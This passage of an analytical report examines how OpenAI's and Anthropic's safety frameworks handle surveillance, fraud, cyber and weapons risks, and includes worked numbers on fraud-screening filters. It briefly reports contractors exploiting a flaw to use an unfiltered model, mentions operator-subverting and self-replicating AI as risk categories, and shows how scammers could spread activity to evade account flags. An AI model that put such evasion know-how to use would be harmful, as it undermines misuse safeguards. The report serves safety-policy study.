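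The appeals court majority put more weight on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government model after deployment. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning affects how much the department can trust a future Claude, but it doesn't connect the two limits to the safety framework.

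Capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards as models become more capable. The limit on autonomous weapons works in the opposite direction, because Anthropic objected that Claude wasn't capable enough, and a more reliable model would weaken that objection. The surveillance limit becomes more important as models improve, because better models make mass surveillance easier.

A contractual limit can still be firm. Anthropic weakened the release condition in its safety framework in 2026 but kept these two limits, even though it says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*).

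### Why surveillance fits the entry rules badly

Surveillance mostly leads to harms that OpenAI's severity criterion doesn't count, such as fear, self-censorship and arrests, spread over many people and many years. Lakana 360 would have to cause $8,000 of damage for every SIM card it monitors to reach OpenAI's $200 billion minimum, and there is no accepted way to put a dollar value on the harm of a tapped phone. A government could also use surveillance to locate the targets of a mass killing. The killing would be severe enough to meet the criterion, but the model would have contributed only one early step.

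The slow build-up of harm also counts against including surveillance, unless the harm is irremediable. It might be, because these agencies were watching journalists, activists and opposition politicians, who are often the people who force a government to stop. Mowshowitz made a similar point about persuasion.

The other criteria are easier to meet. The route to harm is already visible. States ran mass surveillance long before 2021, but a lone consultant probably couldn't have built a national interception platform then. Developers could test the relevant skills safely by giving a model records of invented people and checking how many accounts it links correctly.

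Anthropic defines catastrophe more loosely, so its definition could more easily include surveillance. In January 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Such totalitarianism seems to be the kind of global destabilisation that Anthropic's framework is meant to address, but the framework has no threshold for it.

Safety frameworks fit legitimate customers even less well, because they mostly assume that the developer wants to keep dangerous users out. In biology, a developer can give trusted researchers more access because their credentials are some evidence that they are safe. A state security service can easily prove who it is, but its identity may be the reason to worry. Real-time blocking doesn't help if the customer's version runs without it, as the government version of Claude does.

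### Should legislatures decide?

Some people think a company shouldn't set any limits on lawful government use. Elected legislators can hold hearings, weigh privacy against security and write a rule that binds every supplier, and voters can remove them if they get it wrong. A company's rule covers only its own products, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that AI companies are making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (Boston 25 News).

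Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline government business but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. Thayer writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Blanche's argument would leave the decision with the executive branch, which conducts the surveillance. That protects citizens less than a limit set by Congress, which could restrain the executive.

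The case for relying on legislatures is strong where the law is up to date and courts enforce it. Amodei responds that American law has fallen behind. If Congress passed a clear rule on using AI to analyse data the government already holds, Anthropic's limit would matter much less. The case for legislatures is far weaker in a country like Mali, where the law already required a court order and the platform's designer got around that requirement.

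### The grade for surveillance

The grades are based on version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's, and both companies' practice up to November 2026. Anthropic gets a separate column for government contracts because its safeguards there are so different.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic, ordinary accounts | Anthropic, US defence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Part | Part | Part |
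| Capability threshold | None | None | None |
| Evaluation before release | None required | None required | None required |
| Required safeguard | None | None | None |
| Test of the safeguard | None required | None required | None required |
| Release condition | None | None | Part, on past practice |
| Monitoring and public reporting | At least part | Full | None |

Both companies cover surveillance thinly. Anthropic earns full marks for its reporting on ordinary accounts because it names likely state operators, describes their methods and admits where Claude complied.

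For defence work, Anthropic gets a partial mark for its release condition. It refused to keep supplying Claude without the two limits, but no framework required it to refuse, and it could accept different terms in its next contract. It gets no mark for monitoring because it could not directly check whether the department was respecting either limit.

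## Telling a deliberate exclusion from an organizational default

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business rather than drop its limit on mass surveillance of Americans, yet its safety framework has no threshold for surveillance. The company's leaders have clearly thought about the danger, but that doesn't show that anyone considered whether the framework should cover it.

An exclusion is deliberate when someone at the company considered the domain and gave a reason for leaving it out. It is an organizational default when nobody made a decision about the domain and the omission followed from an inherited list, a boundary between teams or the tools already at hand. Critics can dispute the reason for a deliberate exclusion, but a default has no such reason, so they first have to get someone to consider the question. Either kind of exclusion can be right or wrong, since a company may reason badly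 about one domain and happen to be right to omit another it never considered.

### Five tests

Outsiders rarely see the meeting at which a company settled its list, if there was one. They can still ask five questions about the documents it published:

1. Did the company publish a reason when it left the domain out?
2. Did it consider alternatives, such as a lower threshold or further research?
3. Does it apply the same reason to the domains it covers?
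4. Does its position change when the evidence changes?
5. Does a named team own the domain, with the power to propose a threshold?

OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is a good example of a deliberate exclusion. When OpenAI removed its nuclear threshold in April 2025, it explained the decision in the same document and moved nuclear weapons to a research category instead of dropping the subject. It had already pointed to the reason in the first version of the framework, where it noted that biological and chemical weapons have less onerous material requirements than the other weapons in their group. A reason given before or with a decision is better evidence that an exclusion was deliberate than one given only after a journalist asks.

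Anthropic's treatment of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, is another example of a decision that was evidently deliberate, even if one disagrees with it. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the threshold for this ability to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It admitted in its changelog that it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the ability, at the level first described, didn't call for stronger safeguards.

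Consistency is harder to check, because a company can apply the same reason differently in a part of its framework that few people read. OpenAI's research category for autonomous replication covers a model that can sustain itself and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". OpenAI therefore accepts that many smaller crimes can add up to severe harm, and it includes crimes that a person instructs the model to commit. If small crimes count together when a self-sustaining model commits them, it is hard to see why a scammer's thefts using an ordinary model shouldn't at least merit a research category.

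A developer's change of position can also be too convenient. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may already give significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. The new definition may describe the danger better, but the models would apparently have come much closer to meeting the old one.

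Mowshowitz thinks any leading developer will move the line if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing it. He says he takes the documents seriously but no longer literally. A grader should therefore give more credit to a company that stated in advance what evidence would change its mind.

The ownership test is whether someone has the job of asking if a domain belongs in the framework. Most of these domains have staff, but their work may not include that job. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described Threat Intelligence as a dedicated team and gave fraud its own chapter in the team's report, but investigators who ban scammers may have no say over capability thresholds.

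The published reason and the alternatives are the best evidence that someone made a decision. The other tests mostly show whether anyone is keeping that decision up to date. A company can carefully decide on an exclusion in 2025 and never review it, and by 2027 the exclusion will in effect be a default.

### The category lists from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Document | Categories with thresholds | Other domains |
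|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | A standing search for unknown risks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Nuclear and radiological weapons and most of autonomy moved to research; persuasion dropped |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Cyber operations under assessment |
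| July 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models; automated research | No separate list of domains under assessment |

None of these documents has a separate category for fraud, conventional weapons or surveillance. For these three, the question is whether anyone considered adding one.

OpenAI described its first list as a minimal set of "tripwires", the abilities that would have to emerge before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. On this view, a domain doesn't need its own category if an attacker would need one of the abilities already listed. Scams came under persuasion, and attacks on industrial systems under cyber.

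Under this design, removing one tripwire can expose several domains. When OpenAI explained why it dropped persuasion in 2025, it didn't mention scams. In version 2, OpenAI refers to social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or money) only as something a model might need to carry out, say, a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI seems to have dropped fraud as a side effect of its decision about persuasion.

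OpenAI wrote in 2023 that "operational efficiencies" and a wish to keep its original list compact had also influenced which risks it grouped together. It called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and expected to expand it, but later reduced the tracked categories from four to three. Its new research categories still cover several of the old subjects.

In 2023, OpenAI's framework rated a model Critical for cyber if it could find and exploit flaws across all software projects. Version 2 narrowed this to many hardened, real-world critical systems. But the explanation beside the new threshold still describes the danger as exploits "for all software" and mentions military and industrial systems in nearly the same words as before. OpenAI seems to have revised the threshold and left the explanation mostly unchanged. The slip is trivial in itself, but it suggests that industrial systems are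 in the framework because of a phrase kept from 2023, without separate analysis.

The companies also borrowed from each other. OpenAI credits Meta with part of the inspiration for its five criteria, and says its reports on capabilities and safeguards have a parallel at Anthropic. Anthropic credits METR with the idea behind its policy. It says its choice of dangers drew on conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, as well as commissioned research, experts, forecasters, published work and internal discussions.

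Borrowing is sensible when nobody has much experience, but it can lead companies, like legislatures, to leave out the same domain without judging it independently. Borrowed criteria can have a similar effect, because a company may adopt a rule for good general reasons without checking every domain it excludes.

Anthropic's list changed most between May 2025 and February 2026. By its February Risk Report, Anthropic had four categories, which no longer included nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyber. The changelog entry for the new policy calls it a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning, but the entry mentions none of the three. In the changelog for version 2.2, by contrast, Anthropic used a full paragraph to explain why its security standard excluded certain kinds of insider.

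### What Anthropic said about cyber in 2025

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic kept a separate list of abilities that could pose serious risks but for which it couldn't yet define a threshold. Its only entry was cyber operations, meaning the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks. Anthropic promised to consult experts and run specialised tests, before or after release, to work out the threshold and the required safeguards for a later version. It hoped to publish updates about every six months.

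Anthropic said that by the time models reached this level, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Such evidence would have been a good reason to drop the threshold. Version 3.4 omits the threshold but contains no finding that Anthropic no longer needs one.

The same document mentions another danger that Anthropic expected to address later, an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals, and Anthropic set a threshold for it in 2026. Persuasion got only a footnote, in which Anthropic recognised the risk but said it didn't understand the ability well enough to make commitments. That reason is clear, but Anthropic applied it unevenly. In February 2026 it called novel chemical and biological weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model" and still gave them a full chapter.

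Anthropic did much of what it had proposed for cyber. It had suggested tiered access and phased release for models with advanced hacking skills, and it now limits Mythos 5 to invited users. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the policy, describes the earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview as a separate judgment about cyber risk that the policy didn't require, which fits the policy's text.

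Anthropic also ranks cyber highly when it protects its models from copying. It treats cyber like biology there, though not when it sets thresholds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, describes how the company defines a successful distillation attack, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. One condition is that the rival's model improves on tests Anthropic considers high-risk, which cover coding, hacking and biology.

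All this makes it very unlikely that Anthropic forgot about cyber. But its move from saying "we are working on a threshold" to having none is undocumented.

### How defaults arise

Both companies' documents describe who does what and when. The following mechanisms are inferences from those descriptions, and staff testimony could confirm or refute them.

The people who catch misuse tend to work separately from those who set thresholds. OpenAI's original 2023 design addressed this by giving its Preparedness team the job of collecting evidence of misuse, watching for new kinds of catastrophic risk and making the case for adding them. The team was to report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI still uses past misuse to inform the threat models for the categories it tracks. It promises to review those categories periodically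 or when it learns something significant, but no longer names a team that must propose new ones.

The two kinds of team may also measure different things. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), investigators assess uplift by how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, while Anthropic's weapons thresholds describe what kind of person could build a weapon with the model's help. If an investigator found that Claude let a scammer reach ten times as many victims, there would be no threshold to compare that result with.

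Reviews also tend to follow new models. OpenAI's framework applies when the company plans a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic started a full assessment when a model had about four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements to fine-tuning and similar methods. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also ask for one. These rules suit biology, where the main worry is what the next model can do, but they suit fraud badly because a criminal can build a much larger operation with a model that hasn't changed.

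Anthropic's newer Risk Reports are an improvement because they come out on a schedule, whether or not there is a new model. But Anthropic only has to publish an analysis between reports when a model raises the risks the company already covers, so a surge in surveillance by customers using an old model wouldn't require one.

Existing tests can also reinforce a developer's list of risk categories. OpenAI organised its first categories partly so that specialists in each domain could build tests for it, and good tests help a domain meet the requirement that a danger be measurable. Without specialists, a domain stays unmeasured, and an outsider may conclude that the danger can't be measured when the real reason is a lack of investment. This explanation doesn't fully account for fraud, since OpenAI had its MakeMePay test and still created no category for the results.

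Finally, a law can lock in a list of risks that legislators took partly from the companies. Anthropic (2026) lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy on its Transparency Hub. A company with two such documents can satisfy a new legal category without reconsidering its voluntary list. But the law can also disrupt a default. OpenAI is addressing manipulation again in its legal framework because the European code lists it.

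### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The clearest example of an organizational default involves biological weapons, the domain where Anthropic's safeguards are strongest. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, and the figures here come from The Next Web's account of that report.

Anthropic first deployed models with biological blocking classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have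 got a job at one of the vendors trying to break the models' safeguards.

The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers. To find a problem later, staff would have had to search the raw transcripts.

Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

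Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, although this judgment depends on how well Sonnet picked out the dangerous transcripts. Anthropic also concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The exception behind the flag may have begun as a reasonable decision. In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed its rules for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, requiring access controls and monitoring instead of the intensive testing it requires for general release. Nobody seems to have decided that 50,000 outside contractors qualified for the looser rules. The monitoring meant to justify those rules was also missing.

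No stated policy supported the result. In a February 2026 report, while the gap was still open, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring among its protections and said it manually vetted customers who received exemptions. A vaccine researcher therefore had to persuade Anthropic to switch off a filter that wasn't applied to contractors. Anthropic now says the report didn't consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to The Next Web, it has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

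A tip from outside Anthropic revealed a similar failure in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers that could block responses. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

Biology had a threshold, a dedicated set of tools and a public commitment to keep them running, all of which fraud and surveillance lack. Anthropic still left a large group of users unprotected for eleven months without anyone deciding to. This makes it more plausible that whole domains could be missing from a framework for equally mundane reasons, though it doesn't prove that any particular one is.

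### Commercial cost and unpublished decisions

A more cynical explanation is that companies leave out the domains where strict safeguards would cost them the most. A threshold can delay a launch, whereas banning a scammer costs almost nothing. Strict safeguards in the missing domains would also affect many paying customers, who want the same translations, articles and data analysis that scammers, propagandists and intelligence agencies do. A biological classifier, by contrast, mostly inconveniences a fairly small number of scientists.

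OpenAI has said that it wants to limit disruption. In 2023 it gave this as one reason for having separate risk categories, since safeguards for a single domain could make "broader, more disruptive actions" less necessary. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI asks the Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. These statements are about the design of the whole framework and don't show that OpenAI excluded any domain because covering it would be too disruptive.

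Commercial cost also poorly predicts which domains are on the lists. OpenAI tracks cyber even though its safeguards there can interrupt legitimate programming. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 although no threshold requires it to, and it kept its limit on surveillance even though it estimates the cost in the billions. Cost is most plausible as an explanation for persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category, which could have blocked a release, while models were becoming more persuasive.

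If cost did decide that case, the exclusion was still deliberate, but the published reason wasn't the real one. An internal estimate of what a persuasion threshold would cost, dated before April 2025, would be strong evidence that it did. Without such evidence, outsiders can't distinguish a commercial decision from a sincere one that also saved money.

Companies accused of excluding a domain by default can fairly reply that they don't publish every decision. OpenAI says it documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally. Anthropic sometimes roughly estimates the expected damage from a threat, multiplying each harm by its probability, and at other times reasons informally. It may well have done this for fraud or surveillance without publishing the result. In its March 2025 update, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its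 safeguards, and it deployed upgraded safeguards two months later.

Some evidence suggests that the published documents omit real disagreements. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages review the August Risk Report, and published the review. According to The Next Web, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Without that unusual review, readers would have seen only the new rating.

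This defence is stronger for some domains than for others. Explaining in detail why a company can't test nuclear knowledge might reveal something sensitive. Explaining why scams don't meet the definition of catastrophe wouldn't help scammers, so silence about fraud is better evidence that the company never wrote an explanation. Experts outside the company also can't correct a judgment it hasn't published. It is fair to call an unexplained exclusion an apparent default, and to change that verdict if the company produces a dated record of the decision.

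### Verdicts on the main exclusions

The verdicts concern the lack of a threshold in each company's voluntary framework. High confidence means the published documents nearly settle the verdict, and low confidence means one internal memo could easily reverse it.

| Exclusion | Verdict | Confidence | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, OpenAI | Judgment | High | Records showing that nobody compared persuasion with the five criteria |
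| Cyberattacks, Anthropic | Mixed | Medium | A finding from the promised assessment that a threshold was unnecessary |
| Fraud, both companies | Default | Medium | A document from before the lists were settled that weighs fraud losses against the severity bar |
| Infrastructure as a separate target, both companies | Default | Low | A threat model that considers industrial engineering and deliberately places it under cyber |
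| Conventional weapons, OpenAI | Default | Medium | An assessment of bombs, firearms or missiles against the criteria |
| Conventional weapons, Anthropic | Mixed | Medium | A stated reason for adding or rejecting a threshold after the drone tests |
| Surveillance, OpenAI | Default | Medium | An assessment of surveillance against the criteria |
| Surveillance, Anthropic | Default | Low | Evidence that leaders considered a threshold and preferred contractual limits |

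We can be highly confident that OpenAI excluded persuasion deliberately, because it named the category and stated that it didn't fit. Its reasoning is thin, though, which leaves room for doubt about whether it decided well. OpenAI didn't explain why persuasion wasn't included in the new research categories, and it hasn't publicly revisited the decision in its voluntary framework since the experiments with professional canvassers.

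Fraud is harder to classify at Anthropic than at OpenAI. In a passage about risks outside the framework, Anthropic's version 2.2 lists fraud among the uses its Usage Policy prohibits, so someone knew that the framework didn't cover it. But Anthropic gave no reason for putting fraud outside the framework, and the passage reads more like a description of how the company had already divided the work than a decision about where fraud should go.

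The conclusion about infrastructure is the least certain, because a thoughtful person might treat it as part of cyber, and OpenAI's internal threat model for cyber may discuss power stations at length. The main evidence for an organizational default is the wording reused from 2023 and the lack of a published reason for leaving out poorly defended utilities.

Anthropic's stated reasons for postponing tests of weapons development count as a deliberate judgment about states and arms companies. Those reasons don't apply to a lone attacker with a gun or a homemade bomb, and neither the company's 2025 policy nor its 2026 policy addresses that case, so the exclusion as a whole can be called deliberate only in part.

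Anthropic's governance rules suggest how a gap in surveillance safeguards can persist at a company that cares about the subject. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Because the policy has no surveillance threshold, the officer could approve a contract for mass surveillance as consistent with it.

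## Deciding whether a gap should be closed, and how

Whether to close a gap depends on the harm and on what a safeguard could achieve, regardless of how the gap arose. Even if a company left out a domain because it overlooked it, leaving it out may have been the right choice.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the usual stages of established risk management in order: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, judging whether they are acceptable, and reducing those that aren't. During planning, an organisation chooses which kinds of harm to emphasise and how much risk it will accept. OpenAI's severity criterion is one such choice, so people who argue about a missing threshold may actually disagree about the criterion. General risk standards also let an organisation accept a risk without reducing it, so a gap can be legitimate if someone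 has compared the risk with criteria the company set beforehand.

### Five questions, in order

1. How large is the harm, added up over a stated period?
2. How much of it does the model cause, compared with what people would do without it?
3. Can the developer see the misuse?
4. Who else could stop it, and at what stage?
5. What would a safeguard cost honest users?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. If the model adds almost nothing to a harm, even a perfect safeguard will prevent almost none of it, and the developer can stop at the second question. If the developer can't see the misuse, monitoring won't help, and it has to change the model or the terms on which it supplies the model. The safeguard's drawbacks come last because whether they are acceptable depends on how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

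| Domain | Size of harm | Model's part so far | What the developer sees | Who else could stop it | Honest users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Very large in total | Probably small, but growing cheaper | Scammers' messages, rarely payments | Banks, platforms, phone companies, police | Anyone who translates or sells |
| Covert influence campaigns | Usually small | Cheaper text and fake accounts | Drafts and plans | Platforms, journalists | Writers and campaigners |
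| Persuasion in conversation | Unknown | Nearly all of it | The conversation | Almost nobody | People who want a frank argument |
| Infrastructure attacks | Possibly severe | Speed and finding targets | Code and plans | Utilities | Engineers and security staff |
| Lone attacks | Up to dozens of deaths | Unclear | The conversation | Police, if someone tells them | Novelists, people in distress |
| Weapons development | Possibly severe | Labour, mostly for skilled people | Code and designs | Export-control agencies | Robotics engineers |
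| Surveillance | Grave but hard to price | Cheap analysis | Much on ordinary accounts, little on some government ones | Courts and legislatures, where they work | Data analysts |

The fourth question separates domains that otherwise look alike. A social network can remove a covert campaign that the developer missed, but no third party is present when a voter talks privately to a chatbot. In surveillance, the institution that would normally stop the misuse is often the one committing it.

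### The case for leaving a gap

A threshold works only if the company will stop when a model crosses it, and stopping is disruptive. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026, besides pausing training, OpenAI kept many research workloads related to Astra or to cyber on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. All of this followed from one breach and one threshold. A company with ten such thresholds would have to halt often, and its staff would be tempted to interpret each one more loosely. A fraud threshold would be particularly risky to add because current models already help scammers. If it were set low, they might all cross it at once, and the company would get used to releasing them anyway.

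Even a short list is hard to maintain, as Anthropic's eleven months without biological classifiers on contractor traffic showed. Staffing and error records for each domain would be the best evidence on this point, because they could show whether biological testing got worse as cyber work grew. Without such records, the argument supports having few rules that can stop a release. It applies much less to protections that take less effort, such as the classifiers and investigations Anthropic already runs in domains that have no threshold.

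Other institutions also see more of the crime than AI developers do, and can often act sooner. OpenAI's Jack Stubbs told Fox News that intercepting a scam at first contact reduces the harm most. First contact is often a text message or a strange website, which a phone company or web host may be able to block before any AI developer knows the victim exists. Police also have powers that no developer has. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* describes a new task force, drawing on intelligence from 196 countries, that will freeze bank accounts, shut down communication channels and raid scam compounds. A utility that fixes its passwords is safer from every intruder, whichever AI model they use.

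The fall in Australia's scam losses from their peak is some evidence for this argument. But banks want more help, and the European Banking Federation's *EBF Engagement at the Global Fraud Summit 2026* calls for phone companies and online platforms to take an active part against fraud. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but they also know how many thefts look like ordinary payments.

Offenders can also switch to open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI writes that "criminal groups will adopt whatever tools are available" and concludes that the best response is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. Mali's interception platform and the Chinese software for attacking air defences both ran alongside local models before Anthropic banned their makers. A ban can also remove a developer's only way to observe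 an operation.

Displacement weakens a ban more when more offenders switch to a substitute and when the substitute is more useful to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of banned scammers move to an open-weight model that is 90% as useful to them. The banned scammers as a group keep 72% of the help they had (0.8 × 0.9), so the ban removes 28%. If the substitute were 20% as useful, the ban would remove 84%.

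Fraud looks more like the first case, since translation and flattery don't need the best model, and the open-weight Kimi K3 was one of the most successful sellers in Squire's test. Weapons engineering may be closer to the second. Kimi did far worse than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's drone tests, though the next open-weight release could close that gap. Known cases of switching don't show how common it is, but developers could estimate this by recording how often a banned operation reappears and which model it then uses.

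### The case for closing it

ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues draw on, defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. By that definition, frequent small harms can be a greater risk than a rare disaster. A disaster that cost $200 billion and had a 1% chance of happening each year would cost $2 billion a year on average. If AI caused 1% of the $442 billion that people may lose to scams, those losses would be about $4.4 billion, more than twice as much.

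The 1% chances are invented, and the result depends on them. At the same odds, a pandemic that cost $10 trillion would average $100 billion a year, excluding deaths. The argument is a good reason not to ignore aggregate harm altogether, but it doesn't show that fraud warrants the same safeguards as biological misuse. Better estimates of AI's share of the losses would help more than better estimates of total losses.

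The developer may also be the only company that sees users' conversations with its model. In a scam, the bank sees a customer make a payment, often willingly, but the developer may have had the scammers' invented persona, script and daily reports on that customer for weeks. No other company could have read the Cambodian network's estimates of how much each Indonesian victim could still pay.

This advantage varies by customer. Some organisations use OpenAI's models under zero data retention, which limits what OpenAI keeps of their requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for software developers, says the company adds checks on individual requests from these customers, which can stop an answer partway through. A developer sees nothing on some government systems. The most useful evidence would be how often a developer's tip leads a bank or platform to victims it didn't already know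 about.

Enforcement after the fact often comes too late. The Chinese dating apps reached at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and Lakana 360 survived the ban on its designer. But investigators have closed some propaganda networks while their operators were still setting up accounts. To measure this, developers could publish how much time passed between an operation's first use of a model and its ban, and how many people it reached in that time.

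The arguments for a short list are strongest against new thresholds that can stop a release. They are much weaker against less burdensome measures, several of which go further than a usage policy alone.

### Screening for fraud: a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 10 million accounts, each with 100 conversations a month, or 1 billion conversations in total. One in 100,000 is fraudulent, or 10,000 a month. A filter catches 90% of the fraudulent conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones.

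The filter flags 9,000 fraudulent conversations and about 1 million honest ones. The share of flags that are right is therefore

9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Because fraud is so rare, the filter produces about 111 incorrect flags for every correct one, even though it wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest conversations. Checking each flag for two minutes would take about 210 full-time reviewers. To make even half the flags correct by improving the filter alone, the developer would have to cut the false-flag rate to about a hundredth of its current level.

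Judging whole accounts works better than judging single conversations because scammers repeat themselves. Suppose the 10,000 fraudulent conversations come from 500 accounts, 20 in each. A typical scam account then gets 18 correct flags a month, while an honest account has about a one-in-ten chance of getting any. The developer can wait until an account has several flags before acting.

| Flags needed in a month | Honest accounts caught | Scam accounts caught | Share of caught accounts that are scams |
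|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 952,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| 2 | About 46,400 | 500 | 1.1% |
| 3 | About 1,500 | 500 | 25% |
| 4 | About 36 | 500 | 93% |
| 5 | About 1 | 500 | Over 99% |

The same filter goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect, but it acts later, since a scammer will usually have held five or six fraudulent conversations by the fifth flag.

Real results would be worse, for three reasons. First, the table assumes that false flags fall on honest users at random, but some people's work looks like fraud every day. If 1,000 accounts belonged to people such as fraud-prevention trainers, and the filter wrongly flagged a tenth of their conversations, nearly all of those accounts would reach five flags, and only about a third of the accounts caught would be scams. Second, scammers can spread their work out. If they held two fraudulent conversations on each of 5,000 accounts, a three-flag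 rule would catch only about 8% of those accounts. Third, a 90% catch rate is generous for romance scams, because the safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed them completely.

### Account monitoring and access tiers

OpenAI already judges accounts this way for cyber. If suspicious activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may withdraw a customer's access to its strongest cyber models for up to seven days, and the customer can appeal. A company that builds an app on these models can give each of its users an identifier. OpenAI can then cut off one user, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole company. This design is sensible when the offender is one of the app's users, but it would not have stopped the dating apps, where the offender was the company itself.

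OpenAI expects these checks to affect only a small portion of traffic but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't run the calculation above with real numbers.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. *Cyber Safety*, its guide for users of GPT-5.3-Codex, says the company planned to replace account-level checks with checks on single requests in most cases. At the time, OpenAI was sending suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which was weaker at hacking. Users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity, though OpenAI wanted very few to need to.

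That plan is consistent with the arithmetic because the penalty was mild. An honest programmer who gets one answer from a slightly weaker model loses little, so OpenAI can tolerate many wrong flags. A ban or a police report needs stronger evidence, which an account's history provides. Rerouting wouldn't stop a scammer, though, because older models also translate well.

Identity checks have since grown into a system of tiers. OpenAI approves a particular person or service for advanced cyber work in a particular workspace and product, and requires separate approval for its specialist models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the first testers with Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name them. Fortune also reports that the company sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical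 revenue stream. This gives OpenAI a good reason to keep the programme running, but also a reason to approve applicants.

Tiered access suits work in which honest specialists have credentials, such as testing industrial controls or designing guidance software. It works poorly against fraud because the honest users include everyone who needs a translation. A developer would have to check the identities of millions of people, including dissidents with good reason to stay anonymous, and a scam compound could still register accounts with its workers' real documents. A narrower rule would be more practical, such as checking only business customers who run thousands of automated personas.

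### Capability thresholds and harm triggers

A capability threshold has the clearest record of changing what a company does. OpenAI's cyber threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also burdened honest users, and OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

Thresholds work best where the danger grows with the model's skill, as it does in persuasive conversation and weapons engineering. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, though still exploratory, shows that a developer can write one for persuasion. Thresholds suit fraud less well, since fraud can grow without any improvement in the model.

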